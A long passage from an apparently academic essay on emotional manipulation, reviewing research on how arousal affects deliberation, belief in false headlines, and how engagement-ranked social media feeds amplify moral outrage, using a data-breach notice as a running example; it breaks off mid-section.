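Whether a vivid message corrects an emotion or inflates it depends on how much each reader already feels. Defenders of vivid language can reply that audiences often feel too little, as in Noggle's example of the starving children, but the same message may also reach people who already feel enough. On the earlier invented scale, worry between 2 and 5 fits the leaked email addresses. Suppose the urgent notice adds 3 points to everyone's worry. A customer who had ignored the breach goes from 0 to 3, which is about right, while one who was already at 4 goes to 7, which is a clear overreaction. The shop could avoid this by sending everyone the plain notice first, then sending the vivid one only to customers who hadn't opened the plain one.

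Indifference is a much poorer excuse for false claims. If the shop tells an indifferent customer that the intruder stole her password, she may worry the right amount but about the wrong thing. She will probably change her password and think she has dealt with the danger. When she gets a fraudulent email that appears to come from the shop, she may be no more suspicious of it than before.

A persuader who claims to be correcting indifference should be able to say how much worry would be enough, and should stop once people reach it. If a customer has read the first notice and followed its advice, the shop can't justify sending the other five by saying she is indifferent.

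## What strong arousal does to deliberation

A frightening message can make people worry too much, and the worry may make them worse at deciding what to do. Suppose one of the online shop's customers reads its breach notice, panics and buys the security subscription. The next morning she rereads the notice and finds the free advice she had skipped.

Psychologists have proposed several steps that could lead to such a purchase. Strong arousal narrows her attention to the threat. It leaves her less able to keep several considerations in mind and to ignore irrelevant ones. Feeling safe tonight outweighs next month's bills. She didn't foresee any of this when she was calm, so she took no precautions, such as making a rule against buying anything after midnight. The evidence is better for some steps than for others, and much of it comes from research on stress and sexual arousal, so applying it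 to fear or anger takes some extrapolation.

### Narrower attention

The claim about attention goes back to Easterbrook (1959), who argued in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior* that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues people use. A cue is any information that could guide what someone does. Aroused people keep using central cues, which bear directly on the task, but make less use of peripheral ones, which are only occasionally or partly relevant. A panicking customer might notice that a stranger has her email address but miss the words "though nothing else".

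This narrowing of attention could explain why emotion improves performance on some tasks and disrupts it on others. People do better without peripheral cues that only distract them, but when a task requires combining many pieces of information, they start to miss some that they need. The explanation is plausible, but testing it requires knowing which cues are central before seeing the results, which is easier for a laboratory task than for a decision about one's bank account. Emotion also does not always narrow attention. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which positive emotions broadened it.

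Popular accounts often describe the relation between arousal and performance with the Yerkes-Dodson curve, an inverted U on which people do best when moderately aroused. In the original experiments, published in 1908, Robert Yerkes and John Dodson studied how quickly mice learned to avoid electric shocks of different strengths, which is very different from how well frightened people weigh reasons. The curve also predicts very little unless researchers can say in advance where the peak lies for a particular task. Otherwise, they can fit any result to the curve by assuming that a person was below the peak if fear improved her reasoning and above it if fear made her reasoning worse.

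### Working memory and inhibition

Deliberation relies on what psychologists call executive functions, which include working memory (holding information in mind and manipulating it), cognitive flexibility (switching between tasks or rules) and inhibition. Grant Shields and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of experiments on how acute stress affects these functions. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Dang, 2017) reports that they found stress impaired working memory and cognitive flexibility. It also made people worse at ignoring irrelevant information but better at holding back a habitual response.

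These results don't fit the common idea that stress simply weakens self-control. Dang disputes the split between the two kinds of inhibition because he thinks Shields and colleagues misclassified many of the tasks. For example, they counted the forward span task, in which people repeat a list in order, as a test of inhibition, but Dang considers it a test of working memory. Shields (2017) replies in *Response* that the classification follows earlier research and that Dang's alternative has little support.

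Later evidence for the flexibility finding is mixed. *Acute Stress Attenuates Cognitive Flexibility in Males Only* (2018) reports the impairment in men but not women, and *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* (2023) reports a short-lived improvement.

According to *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, a second meta-analysis found that stress affected decisions under uncertainty only where seeking rewards and taking risks was a bad strategy. Stressed people may give more weight to large, immediate rewards, or they may choose unsystematically without considering every option. Either would fit the customer who buys the subscription at two in the morning. However, laboratory stress typically has nothing to do with the task that follows it. Having to remember digits after giving an unpleasant speech is different from being frightened about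 the thing one is deciding.

### Hot and cold states

The economist George Loewenstein proposed that hunger, craving, sexual desire and similar states make people pursue the goal associated with that state at the expense of other goals. People in a calm ("cold") state also underestimate how an aroused ("hot") state will affect them, which he calls a hot-cold empathy gap. In one study of people addicted to heroin, researchers asked participants how much they would value an extra dose of a heroin substitute a week later. Those who had just received their regular dose valued the extra one about half as highly as those still waiting for their regular dose.

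Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, tested both ideas on 35 male students at Berkeley. The men answered questions on a laptop, using a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"), either in an ordinary state or while masturbating to erotic photographs. In the aroused condition, the program accepted answers only when a man rated his arousal at 75 percent or more. Twenty-four of the men answered in both states, at least a day apart.

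| Question (shortened) | Not aroused | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Would you keep trying to have sex after your date says no? | 20 | 45 |
| Would you slip a woman a drug to increase your chances? | 5 | 26 |
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner whose history you didn't know? | 88 | 69 |
| Would you use one even if she might change her mind while you fetched it? | 86 | 60 |
| Can a woman get pregnant if the man withdraws? | 92 | 92 |
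| Can a good friend give you a sexually transmitted disease? | 86 | 89 |

In the last two rows, the aroused men knew as much about the risks of sex as they did when calm, but they gave those risks less weight. They resemble the customer who fully understands the breach notice and still spends her evening checking her inbox.

The experiment has serious limitations, most of which Ariely and Loewenstein acknowledge. The choices were hypothetical, the sample was small and all male, and nobody supervised the men. Arousal may have made the men more honest rather than changed their preferences, though Ariely and Loewenstein think this unlikely because the effect was about as large for questions that weren't embarrassing. They also couldn't check which answers better predicted behaviour. They suspect the aroused answers did, but if they are wrong, the calm men may have predicted themselves correctly,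 and the results wouldn't be evidence of an empathy gap.

Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, repeated the experiment twice in a laboratory, once with 84 men and women and once with 86. Participants listened to erotic or neutral stories, then answered questions about sexual behaviour and about other things people tend to avoid because of what others might think. Arousal increased willingness on the sexual questions by about half to nearly one standard deviation, in women as well as men, but had no effect on answers to the other questions.

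Imhoff and Schmidt got these results after leaving out people in the erotic condition who reported no arousal and people in the neutral condition who reported some. Those who remained in the erotic group may have been less inhibited to begin with. When Imhoff and Schmidt included everyone, the effect was barely statistically significant in the first experiment and not significant in the second (p = 0.11). A thesis, *Love on the Brain*, also found an effect in 91 men and women, but a smaller one than in the original experiment.

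There is less evidence that sexual arousal spoils judgement about other things. Kim and Zauberman (2013) found that sexual cues made people more impatient for money, and suggested that arousal makes future delays seem longer. But Jahedi, Deck and Ariely (2016), in *Arousal and Economic Decision Making*, found no such effect when 144 men made 80 decisions each, one of which counted for real money. Before every decision, 91 of the men saw an explicit image and the other 53 saw an everyday object. The explicit images also made no difference to arithmetic or choice of snack. They made the men slightly more likely to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, and slightly more willing to gamble for gains. The gamble usually had the higher average payoff, so the aroused men made better choices in that respect.

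Arousal may therefore change which goal people pursue more than it impairs their thinking in general. If fear works the same way, the panicking customer could still calculate the subscription's annual cost correctly but would care less about it. But looking at a picture for a few seconds may be too mild to show what strong arousal does, and terror may have wider effects than desire.

### Emotion and belief in false headlines

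Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, asked 409 people how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions or moods, then showed them 20 political headlines, half of them false. People who reported more emotion tended to rate the false headlines, but not the true ones, as more accurate. This was true of "enthusiastic" and "proud" as well as "scared" and "hostile". On a scale from 1 to 4, the predicted accuracy rating for false headlines rose from 1.50 among people with the least negative emotion to 2.45 among those with the most.

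Few of these people were strongly aroused, though. The average emotion rating was 2.19 out of 5, where 2 means "a little". They also reported their feelings before seeing any headlines, so the study measured general mood rather than emotion about the news.

In four further experiments with 3,884 people in total, Martel and colleagues told some participants to judge headlines by emotion rather than reason, and others to do the opposite. Those told to rely on emotion believed more of the false headlines than those told to rely on reason or given neither instruction. According to a review, *Determinants of individuals’ belief in fake news*, this happened whether or not the headlines suited their politics.

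Martel and colleagues assigned the instructions at random, so their experiment is evidence about causes. But the instructions varied how participants used their feelings, not how strong those feelings were. A person can be very upset and still set her feelings aside when judging a claim, or be almost calm and rely on them. The instructions may also have led some people to report how a headline felt instead of whether they thought it was true.

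The target of an emotion also matters. *Emotions in misinformation studies* (2024) found that most people who got angry after reading false news were sceptical of its claims, while people who accepted false news tended to get angry at real news. Anger can follow from recognizing a lie, so a correlation between anger and false news doesn't show that anger made anyone gullible.

### Emotional rewording and fallacies

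Chen and colleagues came closer to testing what an emotional message does to reasoning. They took short arguments that contained a known fallacy, such as attacking the speaker or assuming that whatever is popular must be right. Language models then rewrote them to evoke one of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, enjoyment, sadness or surprise) while keeping the flawed reasoning. The models used four framings:

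- *storytelling*, which added a personal anecdote
- *imagery*, which added a mental picture
- *vivid language*, which replaced plain words with sensory or emotional ones
- *loaded words*, which replaced them with strongly positive or negative ones.

For example, one argument was that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. A model using imagery added a sentence about watching them dart playfully around the room.

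To check whether the rewriting worked, Chen and colleagues had people rate the emotional appeal of a sample of arguments on a three-point scale, then standardized the ratings so that 0 was average. The originals scored −0.45. The rewritten arguments averaged 0.10 for imagery, 0.08 for loaded words, 0.07 for storytelling and −0.13 for vivid language. They report that the models increased emotional appeal in 94 percent of cases, but this appears to mean 30 of the 32 combinations of model and framing, each with only about six rated arguments.

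The raters also hardly agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.20 between their ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Two other annotators likewise rated the rewritten arguments higher on average (2.41 against 2.08), so the overall increase is probably real. But the ratings are not reliable enough to measure how emotional any single argument was or to rank the framings.

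For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues dropped vivid language, because it often changed the reasoning, and used 200 original arguments and 800 rewritten ones. Three people read each argument and said which emotion they felt most strongly, which of five fallacies it contained (if any), and how convincing it was. The share of arguments that readers identified as fallacious fell from about 91 percent for the originals to about 86 percent for the rewritten ones. Readers' ability to identify the type of fallacy fell more. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when readers miss a type or apply its label wrongly, fell from 0.56 to an average of 0.48, a relative drop of 14.5 percent. The rewritten arguments were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing.

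Emotion may not have caused the drop. Readers reported feeling an emotion only about half the time, and it often wasn't the one the model's wording was meant to evoke. Rewording an argument may simply make its structure harder to see. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar, because arguments with more added words were generally easier to classify. An added sentence leaves the original fallacy intact, whereas loaded words are scattered through it. The experiment also included no sound arguments, so it can't show whether emotional wording makes people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones or just less inclined to call anything a fallacy.

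The scores for each reported feeling don't follow arousal either:

| Strongest emotion the reader felt | F1 score for identifying fallacies |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.53 |
| Anger | 0.50 |
| None | 0.44 |
| Sadness | 0.34 |
| Fear | 0.28 |

Angry readers detected flaws in arguments better than sad readers and better than readers who felt nothing. Anger usually involves more activation than sadness, so if arousal itself impaired detection, angry readers would probably have done worse than sad ones. Fear was associated with poor detection, but it is unclear which caused which. A reader who misses the flaw in an argument that mobile phones will soon kill someone has more reason to be frightened by it than a reader who spots the flaw.

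### Anxiety and the search for information

Some political psychologists think emotion often improves deliberation. According to George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen's affective intelligence theory, people mostly rely on habit while things seem familiar. Anxiety signals that something has changed, so they stop relying on habit and look for new information. Martel and colleagues cite work by MacKuen and by Nicholas Valentino suggesting that anxious people consider opposing views more and may search for better information, whereas anger encourages people to defend what they already think.

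The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon had made a similar point about emotion in general in 1967. A mind that deals with one thing at a time, but has many needs and faces unpredictable threats, must be able to drop what it is doing when something urgent comes up. Simon thought emotion provides this interruption. Without it, a person who smells smoke might finish a minor task before responding. Emotions' priority over other activities (control precedence) is therefore often useful, and a person whose attention narrows to a real emergency isn't thinking badly.

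Martel and colleagues' results count somewhat against the claim that anxiety and anger affect judgement differently, since "nervous" and "hostile" had similar associations with belief in false headlines. But the researchers did not record whether people looked anything up, which is what the theory is mainly about. Anxiety may improve a customer's search for advice about data breaches without helping her judge the results, so she may still believe the first alarming page she finds.

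Relevance may explain some of the conflict. Chen and colleagues cite Isabelle Blanchette, who found in 2006 that emotional content made people worse at reasoning about "if" statements, but whose later work suggests that emotion can help when it is relevant to the problem. Worry about a breach could help someone think about passwords but hinder her in doing her tax return. We would also expect this if emotion directs attention towards what matters, because it would then help only with the things it is about.

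### When reasoning and fit come apart

The effects of strong arousal on deliberation are a poor guide to whether an emotion fits. None of these experiments compared a warranted emotion with an equally strong unwarranted one, and none of the proposed steps gives a reason to expect their effects to differ. Narrowed attention depends on how frightened someone is, not on whether her fear is proportionate to the danger.

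Chen and colleagues note that fear is justified when the house is burning. If a father wakes to thick smoke with his daughter asleep down the hall, the situation merits terror. He may also be unable to remember where the window key is, or fail to consider that the back stairs are safer. His reasoning has suffered, but it would be odd to tell him he was overreacting.

Suppose that after the cancelled picnic, Paul has made Peter mildly resentful of Mary. Peter's heart isn't pounding, and a test of his working memory would show nothing wrong. He can list the pros and cons of inviting Mary next time and weigh them carefully, but he counts the cancelled picnic against her. His resentment still doesn't fit, because Mary did nothing to merit it.

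An overreaction can impair deliberation a little by taking up attention that should have gone elsewhere, as it does for the customer who checks her inbox all evening. But that impairment depends on what else deserves her attention, which is already a question about proportion. Not every overreaction impairs deliberation this way, since Peter's feelings take up hardly any attention. At most, inflating an emotion tends to bring whatever drawbacks greater intensity has, without the danger that would have justified them.

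### Manipulation as bypassing reason

Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that *bypasses* a person's reason. Their clearest cases are subliminal messages and hypnosis, where the target never gets to consider anything. The account seems to extend to emotional appeals if strong emotion shuts down deliberation, but the experiments only modestly support the idea that it does. The men in Ariely and Loewenstein's study still knew the risks, and the readers in Chen and colleagues' study still identified most of the rewritten arguments as fallacious. People usually still reason when their emotions are aroused, but emotion seems to change what they notice and how much weight they give it.

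If the account's defenders require only that deliberation be impaired, not bypassed, the account may count too much as manipulation. A doctor who truthfully tells a patient that her tumour is aggressive may leave her unable to take in another word, but the doctor hasn't manipulated her. A defender can answer that manipulation requires the speaker to get her way *by means of* the impairment. The doctor doesn't do this, since she would prefer the patient to think clearly and may ask her to come back tomorrow before choosing a treatment. This is a good answer, and it also explains why it would be wrong for a doctor to press a consent form on the patient while she was still in shock.

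The opposite problem is harder to solve. Paul manipulates Peter by making him resent Mary, even if Peter deliberates perfectly well afterwards. The defender could say that the resentment itself bypassed Peter's reason. But Paul might have caused it by giving Peter true but carefully selected facts about Mary, which Peter thought over and found persuasive. If the defender says that Peter's reason still failed because it led to resentment Mary didn't merit, the defender is judging Peter's reason by whether his emotions fit. The account then becomes very close to Noggle's, on which manipulators try to move emotions away from what is appropriate.

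The bypassing account better fits the case of Jack, who uses Jill's anxiety about layoffs to win their argument about the holidays. He needs her anxiety to crowd out her reasons for wanting to see her own parents, which is roughly the effect Easterbrook described.

People need different protections against clouded reasoning and unfitting emotion. If the shop had to let customers cancel the subscription within two weeks, the woman who bought it in a panic could reconsider once she had calmed down. A two-week wait would help Peter much less, because he is already calm and may be just as mildly annoyed with Mary at the end of it.

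## Moral outrage on platforms that rank by engagement

Suppose the customer who bought the online shop's subscription in a panic realizes that the shop sent her six alarming texts to sell it. She is justifiably angry and says so on a social network, where strangers like and share her post. The network's software predicts that other people will respond to it too, so it moves the post towards the top of their feeds. Thousands of people read it and form an impression of how furious the shop's customers are.

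Her anger is *moral outrage*, which is anger at a perceived moral violation, usually with a wish to blame or punish. The software uses *engagement ranking*, which orders posts by how many clicks, replies and shares they are likely to draw. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for at least two minutes.

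Critics who say that such platforms make outrage excessive could mean that people express it more often, feel it more strongly, or feel more of it than the events merit. There is fairly good evidence that platforms encourage people to express outrage, and some evidence that the order of a feed can make them slightly angrier while they scroll. None of the main studies tests whether their anger exceeds what the events merit, which would require judging the events as well as measuring the anger.

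### Feeling outrage and expressing it

According to *Morality in the anthropocene*, a review of how the internet affects moral psychology, people are more outraged by immoral acts they learn about online than by those they encounter in person. This may be because the acts that reach them online are more extreme. Someone might see a man jump a queue on her way to work, then see a video of an assault online. If she is angrier about the assault, her anger may be proportionate.

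*Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* reports that people feel stronger punitive emotions about an act when they think others condemn it too. They may be responding reasonably, since widespread condemnation is some evidence that the act was bad, or they may just be catching each other's anger.

A person's posts are an unreliable guide to what she feels. *WTF?! Covid-19, indignation, and the internet*, a philosophical account of indignation, points out that expressing it shows an audience a person's moral commitments and can help her bond with people who share them. She may therefore have a reason to sound angrier than she is. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, studied 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions and found that in "online firestorms" named commenters were more aggressive than anonymous ones. We would expect this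 if people attack partly to show others that they uphold a norm, though named commenters may also have cared more about the issue.

Conversely, a person can be livid and post nothing because she doesn't want an argument. A count of angry posts would leave her out.

### Moral-emotional words and sharing

The best-known evidence that platforms reward outrage comes from Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*. They analysed tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, using a dictionary to count words that are both moral and emotional, and found that each additional word was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. The dictionary includes "kill", "protest" and "compassion", so it covers much besides outrage.

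Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, questioned how far this result generalizes. They reproduced it from the original data, then tested six other collections of tweets on subjects such as COVID-19 and Brexit. Without adjusting for other influences on sharing, such as the author's number of followers, moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of the six. In the other four, the association was negative or not significant. For two collections, they had enough information to repeat the original analysis in full. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 27 percent more sharing in tweets about the Mueller investigation, but only 1 percent more in tweets about COVID-19, which was not statistically significant.

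They also tested a deliberately absurd theory, "XYZ contagion", on which tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The number of these letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections. In five of the six, it predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words did on its own. The letters may predict sharing only because they track something else, such as a tweet's length. So a significant correlation in a huge collection of tweets is weak evidence that outraged wording causes people to share them, although the wording may still have an effect.

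Later work supports a smaller effect than the original study found. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, which Brady and others published in 2025, combines a replication with a meta-analysis. It puts the average increase in sharing at about 13 percent per moral-emotional word (95 percent confidence interval 6 to 20). At that rate, a tweet that would otherwise get 100 retweets would get about 113 with one such word and 144 with three.

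Unlike a bigger sample, experiments can answer the objection about causes. In *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes*, Brady and Van Bavel report five experiments with 2,498 people, in which adding moral-emotional expressions to political messages made people more inclined to share them. The experiments measured intentions, not actual sharing, but factors such as the popularity of a message's author can't explain the result.

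*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that the effect varied with the topic and with how posts assigned blame, and that it sometimes reversed. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that each positive emotional word in tweets about COVID-19 research went with 7.5 percent more retweets, while negative words made no clear difference. Moral-emotional posts seem to have a modest advantage in many political arguments, but not everywhere.

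### Learning from likes

If outraged posts win more likes and shares, people may learn to write more of them. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, looked for this effect in about 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about a passenger forcibly removed from a United Airlines plane. A text classifier identified the tweets that expressed moral outrage.

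The researchers tested whether the likes and shares that users got for expressing outrage one day predicted how much outrage they expressed the next. They adjusted for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had, and how much outrage they had expressed over the past week. Feedback did predict outrage, but only slightly. The model predicted that a user who got twice her usual feedback for expressing outrage would express 2 to 3 percent more of it the next day.

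Brady and colleagues point out that small effects can add up over time and across a large platform. But one can't simply compound the figure daily, because feedback had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer.

People also seem to copy those around them. Users in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage than one would expect from their own ideology, and feedback affected them less, perhaps because they could already see what their network approved of. But people who enjoy expressing outrage may choose to follow extreme accounts.

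To test for causes, the researchers ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a new "network". Some saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the others saw none. They then chose 30 times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to get as many likes as possible. On the first choice, people mostly picked the kind of tweet they had just seen in their network. When outraged tweets earned more likes, both groups chose them more often as the task went on. In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes in the neutral network, and people there learned to post them, so people could also learn restraint from likes.

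These experiments are good evidence that likes and norms can change what people post. However, the participants had an incentive to collect likes, and they could do so without feeling outrage. Brady and colleagues state that all their conclusions concern the expression of outrage, not the emotion itself, and suggest that the design of social media might even separate the two.

### What engagement ranking adds

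A user's feed may be full of anger only because the user follows angry people. To find out what ranking adds, Milli and colleagues had 806 US Twitter users install a browser extension in February 2023. It collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, which were presented in random order.

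The table compares ranked tweets with chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| What users reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| How angry the author seemed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| How angry the tweet made them feel | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| How much they wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

This is direct evidence that a real ranking system showed users angrier tweets than their choices of whom to follow would explain. It is also evidence that users felt angrier, though the anger they felt rose only about half as much as the anger they saw. This comparison is rough because each increase is measured relative to the spread of its own ratings. The ranked tweets also made users slightly happier, so the system seems to have favoured emotional content generally, but among political tweets anger increased far more than any other emotion.

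The audit covers one platform over about two weeks. Participants were asked to consider every tweet, including those they would normally scroll past. They were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 1,256 US users of X during the 2024 election campaign. They used a language model to identify political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. For a week, a browser extension moved these posts down some participants' feeds and added about 11 a day to others', while control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants occasionally rated how angry or sad they felt, on a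 scale from 0 to 100, in short surveys that appeared in their feeds.

Anger fell by 5.05 points (95 percent confidence interval 2.42 to 7.68) when people saw fewer hostile posts and rose by 5.13 points (2.05 to 8.22) when they saw more. Sadness changed in the same directions by about 4 points. In a survey after the experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in the emotions they reported for the past week, so the effects were probably short-lived. However, the survey's five-point scale, from "never" to "all the time", may have been too coarse to detect a small difference. Feelings towards the opposing party still differed afterwards, by a little over 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth.

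Piccardi and colleagues assigned people at random and asked them how they felt, so their experiment is better evidence about felt anger than any count of tweets. But they chose which posts to move, so it shows how the order of a feed can affect people, not how X's own ranking was already affecting them. They found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Engagement ranking might therefore make people angrier mainly by showing them more politics. Milli and colleagues' audit, done a year before the experiment, suggests that ranking also favours angrier political posts. Political tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations).

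A platform might therefore be able to reduce anger without losing much business. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent on X. However, people reposted 1.07 percent of posts when the extension added hostile ones, compared with 0.52 percent in the control group. That difference could be due to chance, but it could also matter to a company that tests every feed change on millions of users.

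*Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026) examines how outraged rhetoric in Korean and US news on YouTube relates to views, likes and comments. The study is observational, so it can't separate the effect of ranking from what audiences would have chosen anyway. Some online hostility also has little to do with ranking. *Social media users experience more political hostility*, a survey across many countries, found that the same status-driven people are hostile both online and face to face.

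### How angry other people seem

People who read an angry post judge how angry its writer was. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, tested how accurate these judgments are. They messaged people within 15 minutes of their tweeting about a divisive topic in US politics and asked how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing. Other people then read the tweets without the writers' names and rated the writers' outrage and happiness on the same seven-point scale.

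In the first study, which had 133 authors and 110 readers, readers' estimates of outrage exceeded authors' own reports by 0.59 points. The gap was 0.58 in a second study with 200 authors and 190 readers, and 0.62 when 350 new readers rated the second study's tweets. So if the shop's customer rated her outrage at 4, readers would put it at about 4.6 on average. Readers did not overestimate happiness. Readers who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated outrage more, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

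Calling this "overperception" assumes that the authors' reports are correct. But a person may have cooled down after posting, or may play down her anger when a university researcher asks about it. The authors might also have exaggerated in their tweets, in which case readers understood the words correctly. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate authors' exaggeration from readers' bias. They suspect that readers' expectations play a large part, because readers' use of social media predicted the gap and several facts about the authors did not.

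The researchers then built two mock feeds from these tweets, matched on how outraged the writers said they had been. Earlier readers had greatly overestimated the writers' outrage for tweets in the first feed and judged it more accurately for those in the second. In an experiment with 600 people, those who saw the first feed rated its members' collective outrage at 5.82 out of 7, compared with 3.53 for the second.

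Much of this difference is unsurprising, because earlier readers had already judged the tweets in the first feed to be angrier. But 5.82 is also higher than 5.30, the average rating those tweets got when people read them one at a time. People seem to give the angriest tweets extra weight when they judge a group.

In an experiment with the same kinds of feed, another 1,200 people answered questions about what the members of the network were like.

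| Belief about the network's members | Feed with overestimated outrage | Feed with outrage judged more accurately |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards their own political side (0–100) | 75 | 56 |
| Warmth towards the other side (0–100) | 16 | 48 |
| Ideological extremity (higher is more extreme) | 1.89 | 1.34 |

People who saw the first feed also thought it was more appropriate to post outraged tweets there. All of these are beliefs about other people, so they don't show that the participants themselves became angrier or more hostile.

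Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found and corrected an error that had duplicated some observations in the first three studies, and still reproduced the results. The reproduction makes a calculation mistake less likely, but it isn't an independent test because it used the same data.

People who overestimate others' anger could become too angry themselves. If everybody seems furious with the shop, a reader may conclude that it did something worse than frighten people into buying a subscription. She is using the crowd to judge how much anger the offence merits, much as Adam Smith suggested using an impartial spectator, but she has misread the crowd. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) mentions the related risk that people who overestimate a post's outrage will escalate in response.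 To confirm that overestimating others' anger increases one's own, researchers would have to correct people's estimates and see whether their own anger falls.

### Whether the outrage is too great

Suppose a ranked feed raises a reader's anger with the shop from 2 to 4 on a ten-point scale. The feed has inflated the anger if the shop's conduct merits about a 2, but has corrected an underreaction if it merits a 4 or 5. The studies can't distinguish these cases because they compare one amount of anger with another, not with the conduct that provoked it. They compare anger under ranked and chronological feeds, under modified and normal feeds, or as reported by an author and guessed by a reader.

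A chronological feed isn't a neutral standard, because it shows whatever people posted last and may leave its readers too calm about a serious wrong that came to light the day before. Users' preferences can't set the standard either, because people may not want to read about an atrocity that they ought to be angry about. When Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the tweets people said they wanted, it contained less anger than the ranked feed but about as much hostility towards the reader's political opponents. The hostility it removed was mainly towards the reader's own side.

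Better detection of outrage in text wouldn't help with this problem. Brady and colleagues developed their classifier partly on tweets about the United Airlines passenger who was injured as staff removed him, and about a viral video in which students appeared to harass a Native American man. Later footage suggested that the encounter in the video was more complicated, and several news outlets issued retractions. A perfect classifier would identify the outraged tweets in both cases, but it wouldn't show whether either crowd was angrier than it should have been.

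Some evidence suggests that online outrage responds to real events. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, found that offline events drove all the major shifts in political hostility on Twitter during the 2020 US election year, and that the most hostile networks magnified them. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* found that tweets were mostly negative about the unrest in Ferguson and mostly positive about same-sex marriage, but that negative language spread further after both good and bad political news. So people's reactions broadly suit the kind of event, but this doesn't show that the reactions are the right size.

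A better test would use pairs of similar wrongs, one clearly worse than the other. Suppose one company knowingly overcharges 100 customers, and another does the same to 10,000. If somebody filmed a furious customer at the first company, engagement ranking might spread that case much further. Researchers could tell all participants the basic facts of both cases, randomly assign them to ranked or chronological feeds, and ask a week later how angry they were about each case. If the ranked feed made people angrier about the smaller fraud than about the larger one, researchers could conclude that the reaction to at least one of them was disproportionate, without deciding exactly how much anger an overcharge merits.

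Such a test would measure individuals' anger, which is different from the total response of a crowd. If 50,000 people are mildly annoyed with a rude shop assistant and each posts one mild rebuke, each may be feeling the right amount of anger, but she still receives 50,000 rebukes. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* raises the possibility that shared condemnation online escalates beyond the optimal level, and suggests that this may help explain online shaming. Excessive total condemnation is a serious problem, but it concerns proportion in punishment and can arise even if nobody's anger is too strong.

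### Outrage at real wrongs

One defense of amplified outrage is that people often feel too little about real wrongs, or don't know about them. *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion* (Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel) notes that people have used online networks to organize revolutions and raise awareness of social issues, and that this depends on spreading moralized content. *How Effective Is Online Outrage?* (Brady and Crockett) discusses an argument by Spring and colleagues that sharing outrage creates common knowledge and helps people act together. For example, a hundred customers who privately resent the shop's texts may each do nothing until they learn that the others resent them too.

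*Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* reports that when other users' fact-checks mark a post as misleading, the replies become more outraged. The people replying have learned that the post's author misled them, which may well merit some anger, especially if it was deliberate. A platform that counted every increase in outrage as inflation would misjudge this case.

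Brady and Crockett agree that outrage can do good, but they think it does more harm than good online, because it may make collective action less effective and discourage people from joining public debate. This is a reason to want less outrage online but, as with the widowed parent's grief, it isn't evidence that the emotion is stronger than its object merits.

The defence refutes the claim that amplified outrage is always inflated. But it gives no reason to expect engagement ranking to stop at the right amount, because a post can keep drawing replies long after its readers are as angry as they should be. Somebody who reads one post about the shop's sales tactics may be about as annoyed as she should be. If she then sees the same story from twenty more accounts, she learns nothing new about what the shop did, yet she spends her evening on the story, just as the shop's customers spent their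 evenings on its texts.

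## Understatement and false reassurance

People can also fear a real danger too little because of how a writer describes it. The writer can make the harm seem milder, less likely or easier to undo than it is, or can leave readers with accurate beliefs but no sense of urgency.

### A soothing notice about a serious breach

Suppose that in a second breach at the online shop, the intruder copies customers' passwords as well as their email addresses. A plain notice might read:

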